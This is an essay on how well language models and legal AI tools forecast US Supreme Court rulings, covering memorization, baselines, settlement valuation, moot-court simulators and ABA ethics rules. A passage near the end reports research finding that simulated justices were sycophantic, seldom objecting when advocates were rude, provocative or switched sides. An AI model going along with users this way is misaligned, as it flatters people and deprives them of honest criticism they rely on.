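A model whose training data ends in the middle of a term can help measure how much memorization raises its accuracy. If it does much better on cases decided before the cutoff than on those decided after, the difference probably comes from memorized results. A simpler check is to give the model only the name of a case and ask who won. A model that answers correctly without the facts or the legal question has memorized the result.

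Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, gave models the text of 8,419 opinions and asked for the topic of each. With 15 topics to choose from, the best model, from DeepSeek, was right 82.4% of the time. With 279 topics, the best was a version of BERT trained on legal text, at 62.4%. The researchers attribute DeepSeek's advantage mainly to its capacity to take in more of an opinion at once, which is a different kind of memory from recalling a ruling. Because the models were given the opinions, the scores are weak evidence of what they would have known without them, despite the paper's title.

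Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date they stopped collecting text. Some also give an earlier date, up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. The later date is the right one for a test, because even patchy coverage can include a famous ruling. It is safer to leave a margin after that date, because a company may update a model under the same name.

Web search can undo these precautions. A model with search switched on can look up the outcome of a decided case. A pending case has no ruling to find, but the model can find news reports, other people's predictions and blog posts about the argument. Using them is fair, since a lawyer can read them too, but a good forecast may reflect a journalist's judgment more than the model's analysis of the briefs. Stiglitz excluded commentary for this reason, and because less prominent cases attract very little of it. Telling a model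 to ignore information it already has does not make a test clean, because nobody can confirm that it complied.

### Deciding a case is a different task

Early users often asked a model to decide a case instead of asking how the Court would decide it. *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (Marginal Revolution, June 2024), a post on an economics blog, quoted an account of an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. The experimenter uploaded the briefs from every merits case decided so far that term and reported that Claude "consistently decides cases correctly". The model's training data ended in August 2023, before the term began, so it could not have included the rulings.

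The trial had other weaknesses. It left out the contentious cases still undecided in June, and the always-reverse rule would also have matched the Court's decisions most of the time. The model was asked for a good legal answer, which will match the Court's answer only when the justices interpret the law the same way.

In many divided cases, a language model's own vote will not match the Court's. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked language models how they would have voted in Supreme Court cases decided since 2006, and placed 32 of them on a left–right scale with 15 justices. Every model was to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. The models still agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, because many of the Court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

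A model that gives its own answer to the legal question may therefore do well on the easy cases but favor the losing side in those that split the present Court six to three. Asking how each justice will vote, and stating explicitly that the question is about what the justices will do, removes that source of error. It also introduces another, because the model then has to rely on what it has learned about each justice's reputation.

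### Four models on every argued case of a term

The most useful test so far is *Predicting the Court*, in which Hayley Stillwell and Sean Harrington evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case of October Term 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so the original versions could not have learned the rulings in training. Their predictions were therefore real forecasts, as long as they could not search the web for rulings already published. Testing every argued case also prevents the selection of cases that suit the models.

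Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the Court's decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from patterns in which justices usually vote together, not from analysis of the case.

To estimate how accurately such knowledge can predict votes, suppose the six conservative justices always vote for the conservative result and the three liberals for the liberal one. This rule gets all nine votes right in a 6–3 decision along ideological lines. In a unanimous decision, it gets six right if the result is conservative and three if it is liberal. In an invented term of 60 cases, with 14 ideological splits, 30 unanimous decisions (half of them conservative) and 16 other cases in which the rule gets five votes right, it would predict 341 of 540 votes correctly, or 63%.

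The party-line rule scores about the same on votes as the always-reverse rule did in OT2024, and neither requires reading a brief. A model that gets 70% of votes right therefore does perhaps seven percentage points better than a newspaper reader could. Studies rarely report the party-line rule as a baseline, but it is a better baseline for votes than a coin toss, and anyone can calculate it from the published decisions.

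The models' second fault was predicting too many ideological splits in politically charged cases that turned on technical points. A case from an earlier term shows how this can happen. In 2024 the Court unanimously held that anti-abortion doctors had no standing to challenge the rules on mifepristone, an abortion pill, because the rules did not injure them in a way that entitled them to sue. Someone reasoning from the justices' views on abortion would have expected a split.

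A model that wrongly predicts a split decision may still pick the right winner. If it predicts a 6–3 reversal and the Court reverses unanimously, it has the winner and six of the nine votes right. If the Court affirms unanimously, it has the winner wrong and only three votes right. In both cases the forecast mischaracterises the dispute, which matters to a lawyer choosing arguments. A party that could win on standing may neglect that argument if the model predicts that ideology will decide the case.

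The models' errors resemble those of Stiglitz's specialised model, which also did better on 6–3 decisions than on unanimous affirmances. A plausible cause is that general-purpose models have also learned from journalism and commentary, which cover the cases that divide the Court far more closely than the many that do not. Stillwell and Harrington's comparison does not separate this from other possible causes.

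Justice Sotomayor told law students in Alabama in April 2026 that such forecasts showed the justices to be "way too predictable" and perhaps not open enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. Stillwell and Harrington's results only partly support her. The justices' alliances make many votes easy to guess, but the Court divided along party lines less often than the models predicted.

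### Three legal tools and a search for phone records

Lawyers more often use commercial products built on these models, and one small experiment tested three such products on a pending case, *Chatrie v. United States*. The case began with a bank robbery in Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to identify the devices that were near a place at a certain time. Google first supplied anonymous data on phones within 150 metres of the bank, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Without going back to a judge, the officer then chose which users to pursue and finally which to identify by name. Google identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

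The trial judge in Chatrie's case thought the warrant probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, but admitted the evidence because the officer had relied on the warrant in good faith. Fifteen judges of the Fourth Circuit heard the appeal together and wrote nine opinions. Seven thought there had been no search, because Chatrie had shared his location with Google; seven thought there had been one; and the chief judge relied on good faith alone. Fourteen of the fifteen voted to uphold the conviction.

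National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published forecasts from Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis Protégé on June 17, 2026, after the argument but before the ruling. Each tool received the same prompt, the petition, both sides' main briefs, the first volume of the record and the argument transcript. All three predicted that the Court would reverse. Two predicted a 5–4 vote, with Roberts, Gorsuch and the three liberals in the majority. The third predicted 7–2, adding Kavanaugh and Barrett.

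The Court ruled 6–3 that there had been a search and left the validity of the warrant to the lower courts, according to *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, an article in Feldman's newsletter, Legalytics. The remand means that the Fourth Circuit's judgment did not survive intact, so a dataset that counts "vacate" as "reverse" would mark all three forecasts as correct. None of them had the right vote count, so each must have misjudged at least one justice.

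The forecasts look better when compared with other signals available at the time. Almost every lower-court judge had refused to exclude the evidence, and the Associated Press had thought the oral argument favoured the police. The reporters misjudged how Chatrie's claim would fare, but their view that police would be able to keep using geofence warrants may still prove correct. Calling something a search usually means that police need a valid warrant, and the Court did not hold that geofence warrants are always invalid.

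The tools were less accurate than the result suggests. They expected the majority to object mainly to the officer's freedom to choose whom to pursue and identify without a judge's approval, but that concerns the validity of the warrant, which the Court did not decide. The reversal also decides very little for Chatrie himself. The trial judge had already assumed in his favour that the warrant was probably unconstitutional and had admitted the evidence anyway, so Chatrie may still lose his appeal even if he wins every argument about the search.

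The always-reverse rule also gets *Chatrie* right. A tool that is right in 82% of cases is only 1.12 times as likely as a rule that is right in 73% to call any one case correctly, so a single success is almost no evidence of skill. The three successes should not be counted separately, because the tools received the same documents and prompt and may run on related models. The National Law Review article presents the exercise only as a practical demonstration, without revealing which tool made which forecast.

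The predicted coalitions also rely a good deal on public knowledge. In *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case about phone location records, Roberts and the Court's liberals required a warrant. Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented, though Gorsuch suggested that such records might be the phone owner's property. Anyone who knew that case could have predicted the votes of most of the seven justices on whom the tools agreed. The tools disagreed on Kavanaugh and Barrett, who had not taken part in *Carpenter*. Those two are usually in the majority, so a forecaster most needed to get their votes right.

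Each tool ran only once, so even the disagreement about Kavanaugh and Barrett is hard to interpret. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and the tool that predicted 7–2 might have predicted 5–4 on a second attempt. Zheng and colleagues ran every test three times and averaged the results, which is a sensible minimum. For a single case, twenty runs would show whether a predicted vote is steady or close to a coin toss. The share of runs that predict reversal is still not a calibrated probability, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

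The prompt may also have influenced the forecasts. It combined two tasks that early users confused, deciding the case as the justices would on the uploaded record and predicting each justice's vote. It also required a separate justification for each justice, "grounded in that Justice's interpretive approach", followed by a majority opinion and a concurrence or dissent. A model that has to explain nine different legal philosophies will probably generate reasons for the justices to disagree, which could contribute to the excess of ideological splits that Stillwell and Harrington observed. A lawyer can test this by asking first only for the outcome and then, in a new conversation, for the votes.

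### The winner, the coalition and the rule

Two other major cases of OT2025 were easier to predict. Feldman discusses them alongside *Chatrie* in an analysis of 56 signed decisions and 495 votes. The analysis compares several ways of reading the argument with ideological scores and with always choosing the petitioner. In *Trump v. Barbara*, about the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, a Washington Post analysis rated the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument. CBS News then reported that the justices seemed sceptical. The administration lost, and Roberts wrote the Court's opinion.

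SCOTUSbot, The Economist's forecasting system, puts questions about pending cases to language models. It also picked the right winner, predicting in *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* that Trump would lose 8–1. Most informed observers expected the same result, so this was not a hard test of the system. Feldman notes that the line-up was much less obvious than the result, and justices from both ideological wings supported the judgment.

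The direction of the ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais*, on race and voting districts, was predictable from the second oral argument. Fox News reported afterwards that the conservative majority seemed "poised to significantly weaken" the Voting Rights Act, and the decision went in that direction. Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch had questioned whether states may consider race in drawing districts at all, and Kavanaugh had suggested that race-based remedies might need a time limit. These were different possible grounds for the same result, and the argument did not make clear which one the majority would adopt.

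That choice determined what the ruling meant for everyone else. A state redrawing its map needed to know whether the Court would strike down the use of race entirely, set a time limit on it or, as happened, make it much harder for plaintiffs to prove a violation. A forecast of "affirm" or "reverse" does not distinguish between these outcomes, and a predicted vote count helps only a little. Most clients with an interest in a Supreme Court case are not parties to it, so the rule the Court adopts matters more to them than which side wins.

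General-purpose models can attempt this harder forecast because they can draft the opinion they expect. The quality of those drafts is difficult to measure. One approach, from Legalytics, scores how closely each of 57 decisions followed the issues and reasoning raised at oral argument. The average was 88.55 out of 100. *Abouammo v. United States*, on where prosecutors may try someone for falsifying a document to obstruct an investigation, scored 92.3. The argument centered on whether the trial could be held where the document was falsified or where the investigation was based, and the Court chose the place of the falsification. *Callais* scored 84.8, one of the lowest results, and *Chatrie* scored 87.8.

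These scores support the common-sense view that narrow legal questions produce more predictable opinions than constitutional disputes. They do not show that anyone could have predicted the opinions, since the coding compared each transcript with a finished decision. A coder who knows which distinction the Court adopted will recognise it in the argument more easily than a lawyer who hears the argument before the decision. The article treats the strong correlation between the final score and its components as validation, but the score is made up of those components, so a strong correlation is largely to be expected.

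In its results, justices who wrote majority opinions averaged 91.4, and those who wrote dissents averaged 86.7. The small gap suggests that oral argument previews the losing reasoning nearly as fully as the winning reasoning. A model given the transcript may therefore be able to list the rules the Court is considering, but predicting which one the Court will choose will be harder.

### Newer models need a newer term

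The four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested are already out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, days after the term's last rulings, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Both companies have released stronger models since. The newest models read long documents more reliably and reason better, so they may well avoid some of the four models' faults.

The improvement may not be automatic. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 got 65% right when it had a justice's profile and the strongest version of GPT-5.6 got 62%, both well behind Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so the more expensive models did not predict better here. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in how many of the rulings they already remembered. Claude Opus 5 recalled the most, and its answers were among those that changed most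 when it received a profile. Still, a lawyer can't assume that the model at the top of the general rankings is the best at forecasting the Court.

Rerunning the OT2025 cases cannot settle the question, because the newest models' training data may include the rulings. The cases of OT2026, which the Court began hearing in October 2026, are the first fair test of those models. Cases still undecided can test any model, provided that someone records the forecasts, with the date, exact prompt and model version, before the Court rules, because later forecasts would not be credible.

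Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, a public contest organised with The Economist, rightly collected human forecasts to compare with the models' while cases were pending. But it covered only several of the term's most consequential cases. These attract the most commentary and include the cases in which general-purpose models are most likely to predict a split that does not happen. The contest can show whether people or models forecast such cases better, but a lawyer with a dispute over bankruptcy or pension law needs results from the rest of the docket.

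A fuller test would run every argued case twice, once without web search and once with it. The first run would measure how well the model predicts from the documents alone, and the second how much reading other people's views of the case improves or worsens the forecast. In a case like *Chatrie*, where the press and the tools predicted different results, the forecast made with web search might be worse.

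## Using a forecast in litigation

Lawyers in a Supreme Court case must make a decision at each stage, with more text to work from each time. Researchers have tested forecasting models at only some of these stages.

| Decision | Text available | Model that could help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition for cert, or oppose a petition | Lower court's opinion, petition, brief in opposition | One trained on both granted and denied petitions | Merits models have learned only from granted cases |
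| Settle after a grant | The same, plus the main briefs as they arrive | Merits model without argument | One term: 40 of 56 cases right, against 41 for always predicting reversal |
| Choose and frame arguments | Drafts, the other side's briefs | General-purpose model as a critic | No measure of whether briefs improve |
| Prepare for argument | All the briefs | Simulated justices | Tests of realism and coverage, none of whether advocates improve |
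| Advise while the case is pending | Argument transcript, the term's other rulings | Merits model with argument | One term: 46 of 56 cases right |

### Before the Court takes the case

A merits model overstates the chance that an ordinary appeals court ruling will be reversed. Its training data contains only cases the justices chose to review, and they reversed in most of them, so the model will probably give a typical ruling something like a 70% chance of reversal. Before the Court decides whether to take the case, the real chance is a little over 1%.

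Suppose an appeals court has upheld a $20 million judgment against a company. With a 1.7% chance of a grant and a 73% chance of reversal after that, the company has a 1.2% chance of escaping the judgment through full review. That chance is worth about $250,000. A forecast that put the chance of reversal at 85% would raise its value to $290,000, while evidence that put the chance of a grant at 5% would raise it to $730,000. The 1.7% average includes petitions from people too poor to pay the filing fee, which almost never succeed, so a company's chance of a grant is higher.

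The grant matters even more to the client who won the $20 million. Before the grant, the judgment is worth about $19.75 million, because nearly 99 in 100 judgments survive. Afterwards, at the usual reversal rate, it is worth $5.4 million. No later forecast is likely to change the value by as much as that $14 million drop.

A model that predicts which petitions the Court will grant would have plenty of data, since the Court considers about 4,000 a year. Accuracy would be a poor way to judge it, because always predicting a denial is right 98.3% of the time. Suppose a model flagged 200 petitions as likely grants, and 40 of the term's 68 grants were among them. Its accuracy would be only 95.3%, but a flagged petition would have a 20% chance of a grant, about twelve times the average. A language model could also help a lawyer assess a claimed conflict between appeals courts, which the Court's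 Rule 10 lists among the reasons for taking a case and which petitioners often exaggerate. The lawyer can ask the model to compare the supposedly conflicting opinions, then read them to check its answer.

### Putting a price on the judgment

The parties can still settle after the Court agrees to hear a case, and the Court will dismiss it if both ask. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, the client's $20 million judgment is worth that amount multiplied by the chance that the Court affirms. That is $5.4 million at the 73% base rate for reversal, and $9 million if a model puts the chance of reversal at 55%. The client's settlement figure therefore changes by $200,000 for each percentage point between the model's forecast and the base rate.

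How far the client should trust the 55% forecast depends on whether it was made before or after oral argument. Without the argument transcript, Stiglitz's model got no more cases right than always predicting reversal, so before argument the client has little reason to move far from 73%. Even with the transcript, the model's forecasts in OT2024 averaged 65%, while the Court reversed in 73% of cases. If that shortfall is systematic and not one term's luck, the client should read 55% as about 63%. The judgment is then worth $7.4 million, which removes almost half of the $3.6 million that the forecast had added to its value.

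A lawyer can also check a forecast against the average for the subject of the case. Stiglitz reports an average forecast of 69% for cases on economic activity and 54% for criminal procedure. A forecast of 55% would be ordinary in a criminal procedure case but unusual in one on economic activity, where the lawyer should find out what produced it before quoting it to the other side.

A settlement also needs the other side's agreement. Suppose each side would spend another $1 million on briefs and argument. If both believe the 73% forecast, the client should accept anything above $4.4 million and the company should pay anything up to $6.4 million, so they can settle. If the client's forecast is 55% and the company's is 73%, the client wants at least $8 million and the company will still pay no more than $6.4 million, so they can't settle even though both may be acting sensibly on their own forecasts.

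The best forecast comes after argument, when both sides have already spent their $1 million. Settling then saves no costs, so two parties with the same forecast gain only relief from risk.

The parties can reduce their risk without ending the case. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the former president paid a dismissed Air Force analyst $142,000 while the case was before the Court and agreed to pay $28,000 more if he lost on immunity. The justices held that enough money was still at stake for them to decide the case. The client here might take $4 million whatever happens and another $6 million if the Court affirms. That package is worth $5.6 million at a 73% chance of reversal and $6.7 million at 55%, so switching between the two forecasts changes its value by only $1.1 million.

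To use a forecast in litigation, a lawyer needs to know how likely a loss is, as well as which side is predicted to win. Mitu Gulati, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told Law360's *Shhh, What AI?* that if AI predicted a 2–1 loss before a Second Circuit panel, "I'll settle the case based on that". But a predicted 2–1 loss could mean a 55% chance of losing or a 90% chance, and these justify very different settlement offers.

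### What "reverse" leaves undecided

The example so far assumes that the client gets $20 million if the Court affirms and nothing if it reverses. But a vacated judgment usually goes back to the lower court, and a reversed one often does too. Suppose the client has a 30% chance of winning the $20 million again on remand and would pay $1 million in fees. Reversal then leaves the client with a claim worth $5 million.

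| Chance of reversal | Value if reversal ends the claim | Value with a 30% chance on remand |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | $5.4 million | $9.1 million |
| 63% | $7.4 million | $10.6 million |
| 55% | $9.0 million | $11.8 million |

When the forecast chance of reversal is 73%, allowing for the chance that the judgment's holder wins again on remand raises the judgment's value about as much as cutting the forecast to 55% would. Merits models don't predict what happens on remand, because their training labels record only the Supreme Court's ruling. The lawyer has to estimate the chance of winning on remand from the record, the arguments the lower court has not yet reached and the likely terms of the ruling.

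The label also hides partial wins. If the Court threw out one category of damages and left $12 million standing, most datasets would record a reversal, even though the client kept most of the money.

Clients who are not parties care mainly about the rule the Court sets. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held 6–3 that an emergency powers statute does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The administration then tried to bring back broad tariffs under a different statute, and the Court of International Trade rejected them in May 2026, as Lat (2026) reports in *Supremely Cringe*. An importer with a perfect forecast of the Supreme Court vote would have known that the first tariffs would fall, but not how long it would be free of tariffs. Blackman writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that FantasySCOTUS has faded partly because interest has shifted from who wins to how the Court rules.

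### Choosing and framing arguments

Editing a brief until a model predicts a win may not improve the chance of winning, because wording can be correlated with winning without causing it. Suppose, for example, that petitioners with a strong argument from a statute's text win 80% of the time and other petitioners win 50%, however their briefs are written. Suppose also that 90 of 100 petitioners with a strong textual argument open the brief with the statute, as do 30 of 100 without one. Briefs that open with the statute would then win 72.5% of the time and the others about 54%, even though opening with the statute has no effect on the outcome.

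In a hypothetical set of 200 briefs, the 120 that open with the statute win 87 cases, or about 73%, and the other 80 win 43, or 54%. A model would correctly learn that opening with the statute predicts a win rate 19 points higher. But a petitioner with a weak textual argument and a 50% chance of winning would still have a 50% chance after moving the statute to page one.

Many hidden causes link the text of real briefs to the outcomes of cases. Strong cases attract good lawyers, and the solicitor general, who represents the federal government, can choose which cases to bring. Similarly, in Roberts's count of questions from the bench, the side that received more questions usually lost, but a lawyer who gave evasive answers to discourage questions would not expect to win more often.

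Running an edited draft through the model shows how the model responds to the edit, not how the justices would. In Stiglitz's system, the forecasting model receives another model's notes on the briefs, so an edit that doesn't change the notes won't change the forecast. To show that wording changes votes, researchers would need to randomly assign readers different versions of the same brief and compare their votes. They could do this with retired judges in a mock case, but not with the justices, because each real case reaches them only once.

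In litigation, models are more useful for criticising a lawyer's work than for forecasting the outcome. Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts* describes an early 2026 survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 US law firms, in which 62% said AI could accurately predict case results, with some limitations. Their lawyers more often use it to confirm their thinking about strategy or find holes in it. The 62% figure only measures opinion, but the firms' use of the tools is sensible, because a lawyer can judge an objection to a draft immediately, while nobody can check a forecast until the Court rules.

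Stillwell and Harrington found that general-purpose models predict too many ideological splits, so a lawyer who asks a model for criticism should also ask for the narrowest ground on which all nine justices might agree.

### Rehearsing against simulated justices

Advocates usually prepare for argument with moot courts, in which colleagues play the justices. A language model can play the justices or the advocate. In July 2025 Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who had won *Williams v. Reed* at the Court, gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from that case and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), which quotes him, adds that the audio needed a lot of editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Unikowsky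 told Law360 that he thought Claude's argument would have won too.

Answering the questions the justices had asked Unikowsky was an easier test for Claude than a real argument. Their follow-ups responded to his answers, so Claude never faced questions about its own. The model's training data ran to March 2025, after the argument and the February ruling, and may have included both. Unikowsky, who also ran the 2024 trial in which Claude 3 Opus decided the term's cases, knows better than most what a good answer sounds like, so the experiment is decent evidence that a model can supply good answers for an advocate to study. It is not evidence that a model can predict votes.

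The best-known account of using a model to prepare for oral argument comes from Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general who argued against the tariffs in *Learning Resources* in November 2025. In a TED talk released in May 2026, he described preparing with mindset, improv and meditation coaches and with an AI system called Harvey, developed with the legal AI company of that name. He said he had trained it on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and everything they had written. He also said it had predicted some questions "almost verbatim", including one from Barrett about licence fees, and had found an "escape route" by which Roberts could rule against the president.

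Greil (2026), in *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI*, asks what "trained" means here. Greil, a law professor who has built a rival tool, estimates that 25 years of opinions and transcripts come to about 120 million tokens, more than a hundred times what most models can take in at once. A developer could search the archive for passages similar to the question and show the model only those, but this finds examples of what Barrett has asked without showing how typical they are. A developer could also fine-tune the model on the whole archive, which is a large project, or sort past questions into categories beforehand and count them. The talk does not make clear which of these methods Harvey used.

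The licence fee prediction is also less striking in context. Katyal dated it to a month before the argument. By then the Federal Circuit's opinion and the government's opening brief had both discussed *Algonquin*, a 1976 case about licence fees on imported oil. Greil points out that a system could have got the question from those two documents without studying Barrett. At the argument, forms of the word "license" came up more than a hundred times, from several justices.

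Blackman (2026), in *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk*, recalls that when Barrett asked about licences, Katyal had to ask her to repeat the question. Blackman, who was in the courtroom, thinks any competent Supreme Court advocate would have won the case, though he admits he wrongly predicted that the government would win. Lat writes that most commentators already expected the administration to lose before the argument. Greil adds that Roberts's reasoning about limits on tariff powers closely tracked a trial judge's opinion in the same litigation. Katyal's preparation may have changed votes, but his talk gives no good evidence that it did.

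The talk left out the information that matters most to other advocates. Greil asks how many questions Harvey predicted in all, how many came up and whether it found any that human colleagues had missed. The total matters because a system that produces 500 questions will match some of the 50 or so an advocate faces. Katyal told Lat that he had no financial relationship with Harvey and had worked with its engineers for free. Gulati offers a partial defence in Bloomberg Law's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026), saying that if a model can find patterns in the justices' questions, the justices are being consistent.

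### What a test of the simulators found

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested models on 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024 rather than relying on anecdotes. They gave a model the facts, the legal question, the argument up to a certain point and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had it write that justice's question. They tried five models with simple prompts and gave three of them tools for searching the case file and looking up the justices' past votes.

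Human readers compared pairs of questions, some real and some simulated, and chose the more realistic. The best simulator, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tools, won 55.6% of its comparisons (counting a tie as half a win), against 41.1% for the justices' real questions. Some of the real remarks were about logistics or procedure, and readers preferred a probing question, so the result doesn't mean that the model's questions are better than the justices'.

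The team also measured how many of the legal issues raised at the real argument appeared in the simulated questions. Each simulator produced 27 questions after an advocate's opening statement, three for each justice. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues, but the best covered only 41% in full. Like Katyal's talk, this measure counts only the successful predictions, so a simulator could ask 20 questions that no justice would ask without lowering its score.

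Some of the models may have done better because they recalled material from their training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data extends past the dates of the arguments, whose transcripts are public. But Meta's Llama 3.3 came third overall with training data that ends in December 2023, so recall cannot explain all of the models' success.

Most of the simulated questions fell into one or two types, such as criticism of the argument or questions about how far a legal rule would reach, while the justices' real questions were more varied. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues report in *Facts & Fictions* that the simulators almost never asked hypothetical questions, which justices use to find where an advocate's rule breaks down. An advocate who practised only with a simulator could arrive at court unprepared for hypotheticals.

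They were also sycophantic, meaning they tended to go along with the user. The team rewrote some of the advocates' answers to include rudeness, political provocation or a sudden switch to the other side's position. Even the best simulators objected to the rudeness less than 40% of the time and to the other two less than 10% of the time. Yet their questions were more combative than the justices' on average, so a simulator can sound hostile and still fail to object when an advocate switches sides.

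The simulators did better with errors of logic. The best models caught more than 80% of the planted examples in seven of ten categories, but struggled with misused numbers and samples. Prompting the model to challenge small logical errors improved the results. Adding a description of each justice's philosophy did not noticeably change the tone, which is a reason to doubt that the simulators were imitating individual justices closely.

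Zhang and colleagues did not test whether practice with a simulator makes anyone a better advocate, and none of their readers had argued an appeal. Newer models may also have fewer of these faults. A lawyer can check for them in a few minutes by deliberately misstating the record, or conceding the main point, and seeing whether the simulator objects. If it doesn't, it may still be useful for producing a long list of questions, but a colleague should play the justice who asks follow-up questions.

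Even a list of likely questions is useful to lawyers who can't afford a formal moot court. Well-funded litigants can hire former judges to help them rehearse. Zhang and colleagues cite Dale Ho, now a judge, who rehearsed a Supreme Court argument in front of a mirror with questions on index cards.

Lawyers also take a risk when they talk publicly about these tools. Daniel Epps, a law professor and former Supreme Court clerk, told Bloomberg Law that Katyal had damaged his credibility with the justices by seeming to claim that he could change their votes. Barrett had already said in 2025 that she had it on "good authority" that lawyers were using AI to predict the justices' questions, according to *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* (Fischer, 2026).

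### While the decision is pending

Forecasts are most accurate after oral argument, when a model can use the transcript and the term's other rulings as they are issued. By then the client has few choices left, so a forecast is mainly useful for deciding what to prepare first.

If the client has already collected the $20 million judgment, reversal may mean paying it back. At a 55% chance of reversal, it would be reckless to spend the money. At 85%, the lawyer should already be drafting the arguments for remand, and the client should be arranging the cash. The lawyer should still plan for the less likely result, because even well-calibrated 85% forecasts are wrong about one time in seven.

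If a client is affected by the Court's rule but not by its judgment, a general-purpose model can list the rules the justices discussed at argument, and the lawyer can work out what the client would have to change under each one. This is useful even if nobody can predict which rule the Court will choose.

### Vendors' claims

Litigation analytics companies already advertise prediction. Stiglitz quotes Lex Machina, a LexisNexis product, as offering to help users "predict outcomes and gain a competitive edge". Pre/Dicta invites lawyers to "anticipate litigation outcomes" and fit their motions to the chance of success. These lines contain no accuracy figure, test period or baseline, so a buyer needs answers to the vendor checklist questions before relying on either product's forecasts.

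Much of what such products supply is counts, which are easier to check than forecasts. If a product reports that a trial judge has granted 20 of 50 motions to dismiss, a lawyer can verify that from the docket. But the figure is a weaker guide to the next motion than it looks, because the 95% interval for the judge's underlying rate runs from about 28% to 54%, and the 50 motions may have concerned quite different claims.

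A tool that works on motions before trial judges may be no use at the Supreme Court. Trial judges decide thousands of similar motions, while the justices pick a few dozen unusual cases. Evidence that a product works in one court doesn't show that it works in the other, and a vendor that advertises a single accuracy figure for "litigation" should be able to break it down by court and type of decision.

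### What the lawyer owes the client

In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. The opinion covers most of the questions that a forecast raises, but it is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

Under the opinion, competence requires a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and checking that suits the task. A forecast is harder to check than a citation because the ruling does not exist yet. The closest a lawyer can come is to check the model's record on earlier cases and confirm that the inputs were accurate. Nicola Shaver, who runs the consultancy Legaltech Hub, told Law360 that lawyers must be able to "stand behind every proposition" they put before a court. The same standard is reasonable for advice to a client about a $20 million offer.

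The opinion also says that a lawyer must consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision, and gives the evaluation of likely litigation outcomes as an example. Settlement is the client's decision under the model rules, and the lawyer owes the client independent judgment and candid advice. For the client with the $20 million judgment, that might mean saying:

> The Court reverses in about 73% of its cases. One model puts the chance of reversal in ours at 55%. Without the argument transcript, the same model did no better than always predicting reversal, so I would not turn down a $6 million offer because of its forecast. I think we have a better than average chance of winning the money again if the Court sends the case back.

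A bare "the software says 55%" would leave out most of what the client needs to know.

The risk to confidentiality depends on what the lawyer uploads. Opinions, filed briefs and transcripts are public, so a forecast based on them reveals little more than the client's interest in the case. Draft briefs, sealed records and the client's lowest acceptable offer are confidential. A rehearsal with a simulated justice is particularly sensitive, because a good one covers all the weak points in the client's case. ABA Formal Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a general clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

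The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for the time spent entering the documents and reviewing the result, but not for the hours the work would have taken by hand.

### When everyone has a forecast

Forecasts may change litigation even if they are only moderately accurate. In his talk *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm* (Niblett, 2025), Anthony Niblett asks how settlements change when both parties can see a prediction. According to Stiglitz, an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Niblett shows that forecasts of legal outcomes narrow the gap between the two sides' beliefs. Niblett may have a commercial interest in this result, since he co-founded Blue J, which sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals, but it is what one would expect from the settlement arithmetic.

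The two sides can agree on a forecast that is wrong. If they accept a 55% chance of reversal in the $20 million case when the true chance is 73%, they will settle for between $8 million and $10 million instead of between $4.4 million and $6.4 million. The case ends sooner, but the company overpays by about $3.6 million.

Sadka, Seira and Woodruff's *Information and Bargaining through Agents* tested predictions in live disputes at Mexico's largest labour court. Giving the parties personalised predictions of how their cases would end nearly doubled the settlement rate. An earlier version of the paper reports that this happened only when the worker was present to receive the prediction, which suggests that some workers' lawyers did not pass it on or had their own reasons to continue. For American lawyers, this is a practical argument for the duty to consult clients. A labour court hears many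 similar claims, however, so its cases should be easier to predict than the Supreme Court's.

Stiglitz welcomes more settlement and better compliance but worries that the law will change more slowly. Models learn from past decisions, so they will tend to predict that old rules survive. If clients drop the cases that models predict they will lose, courts will have fewer chances to reconsider those rules, or to refine them through many small cases that distinguish one situation from another. With fewer new opinions to learn from, the models may also get worse.

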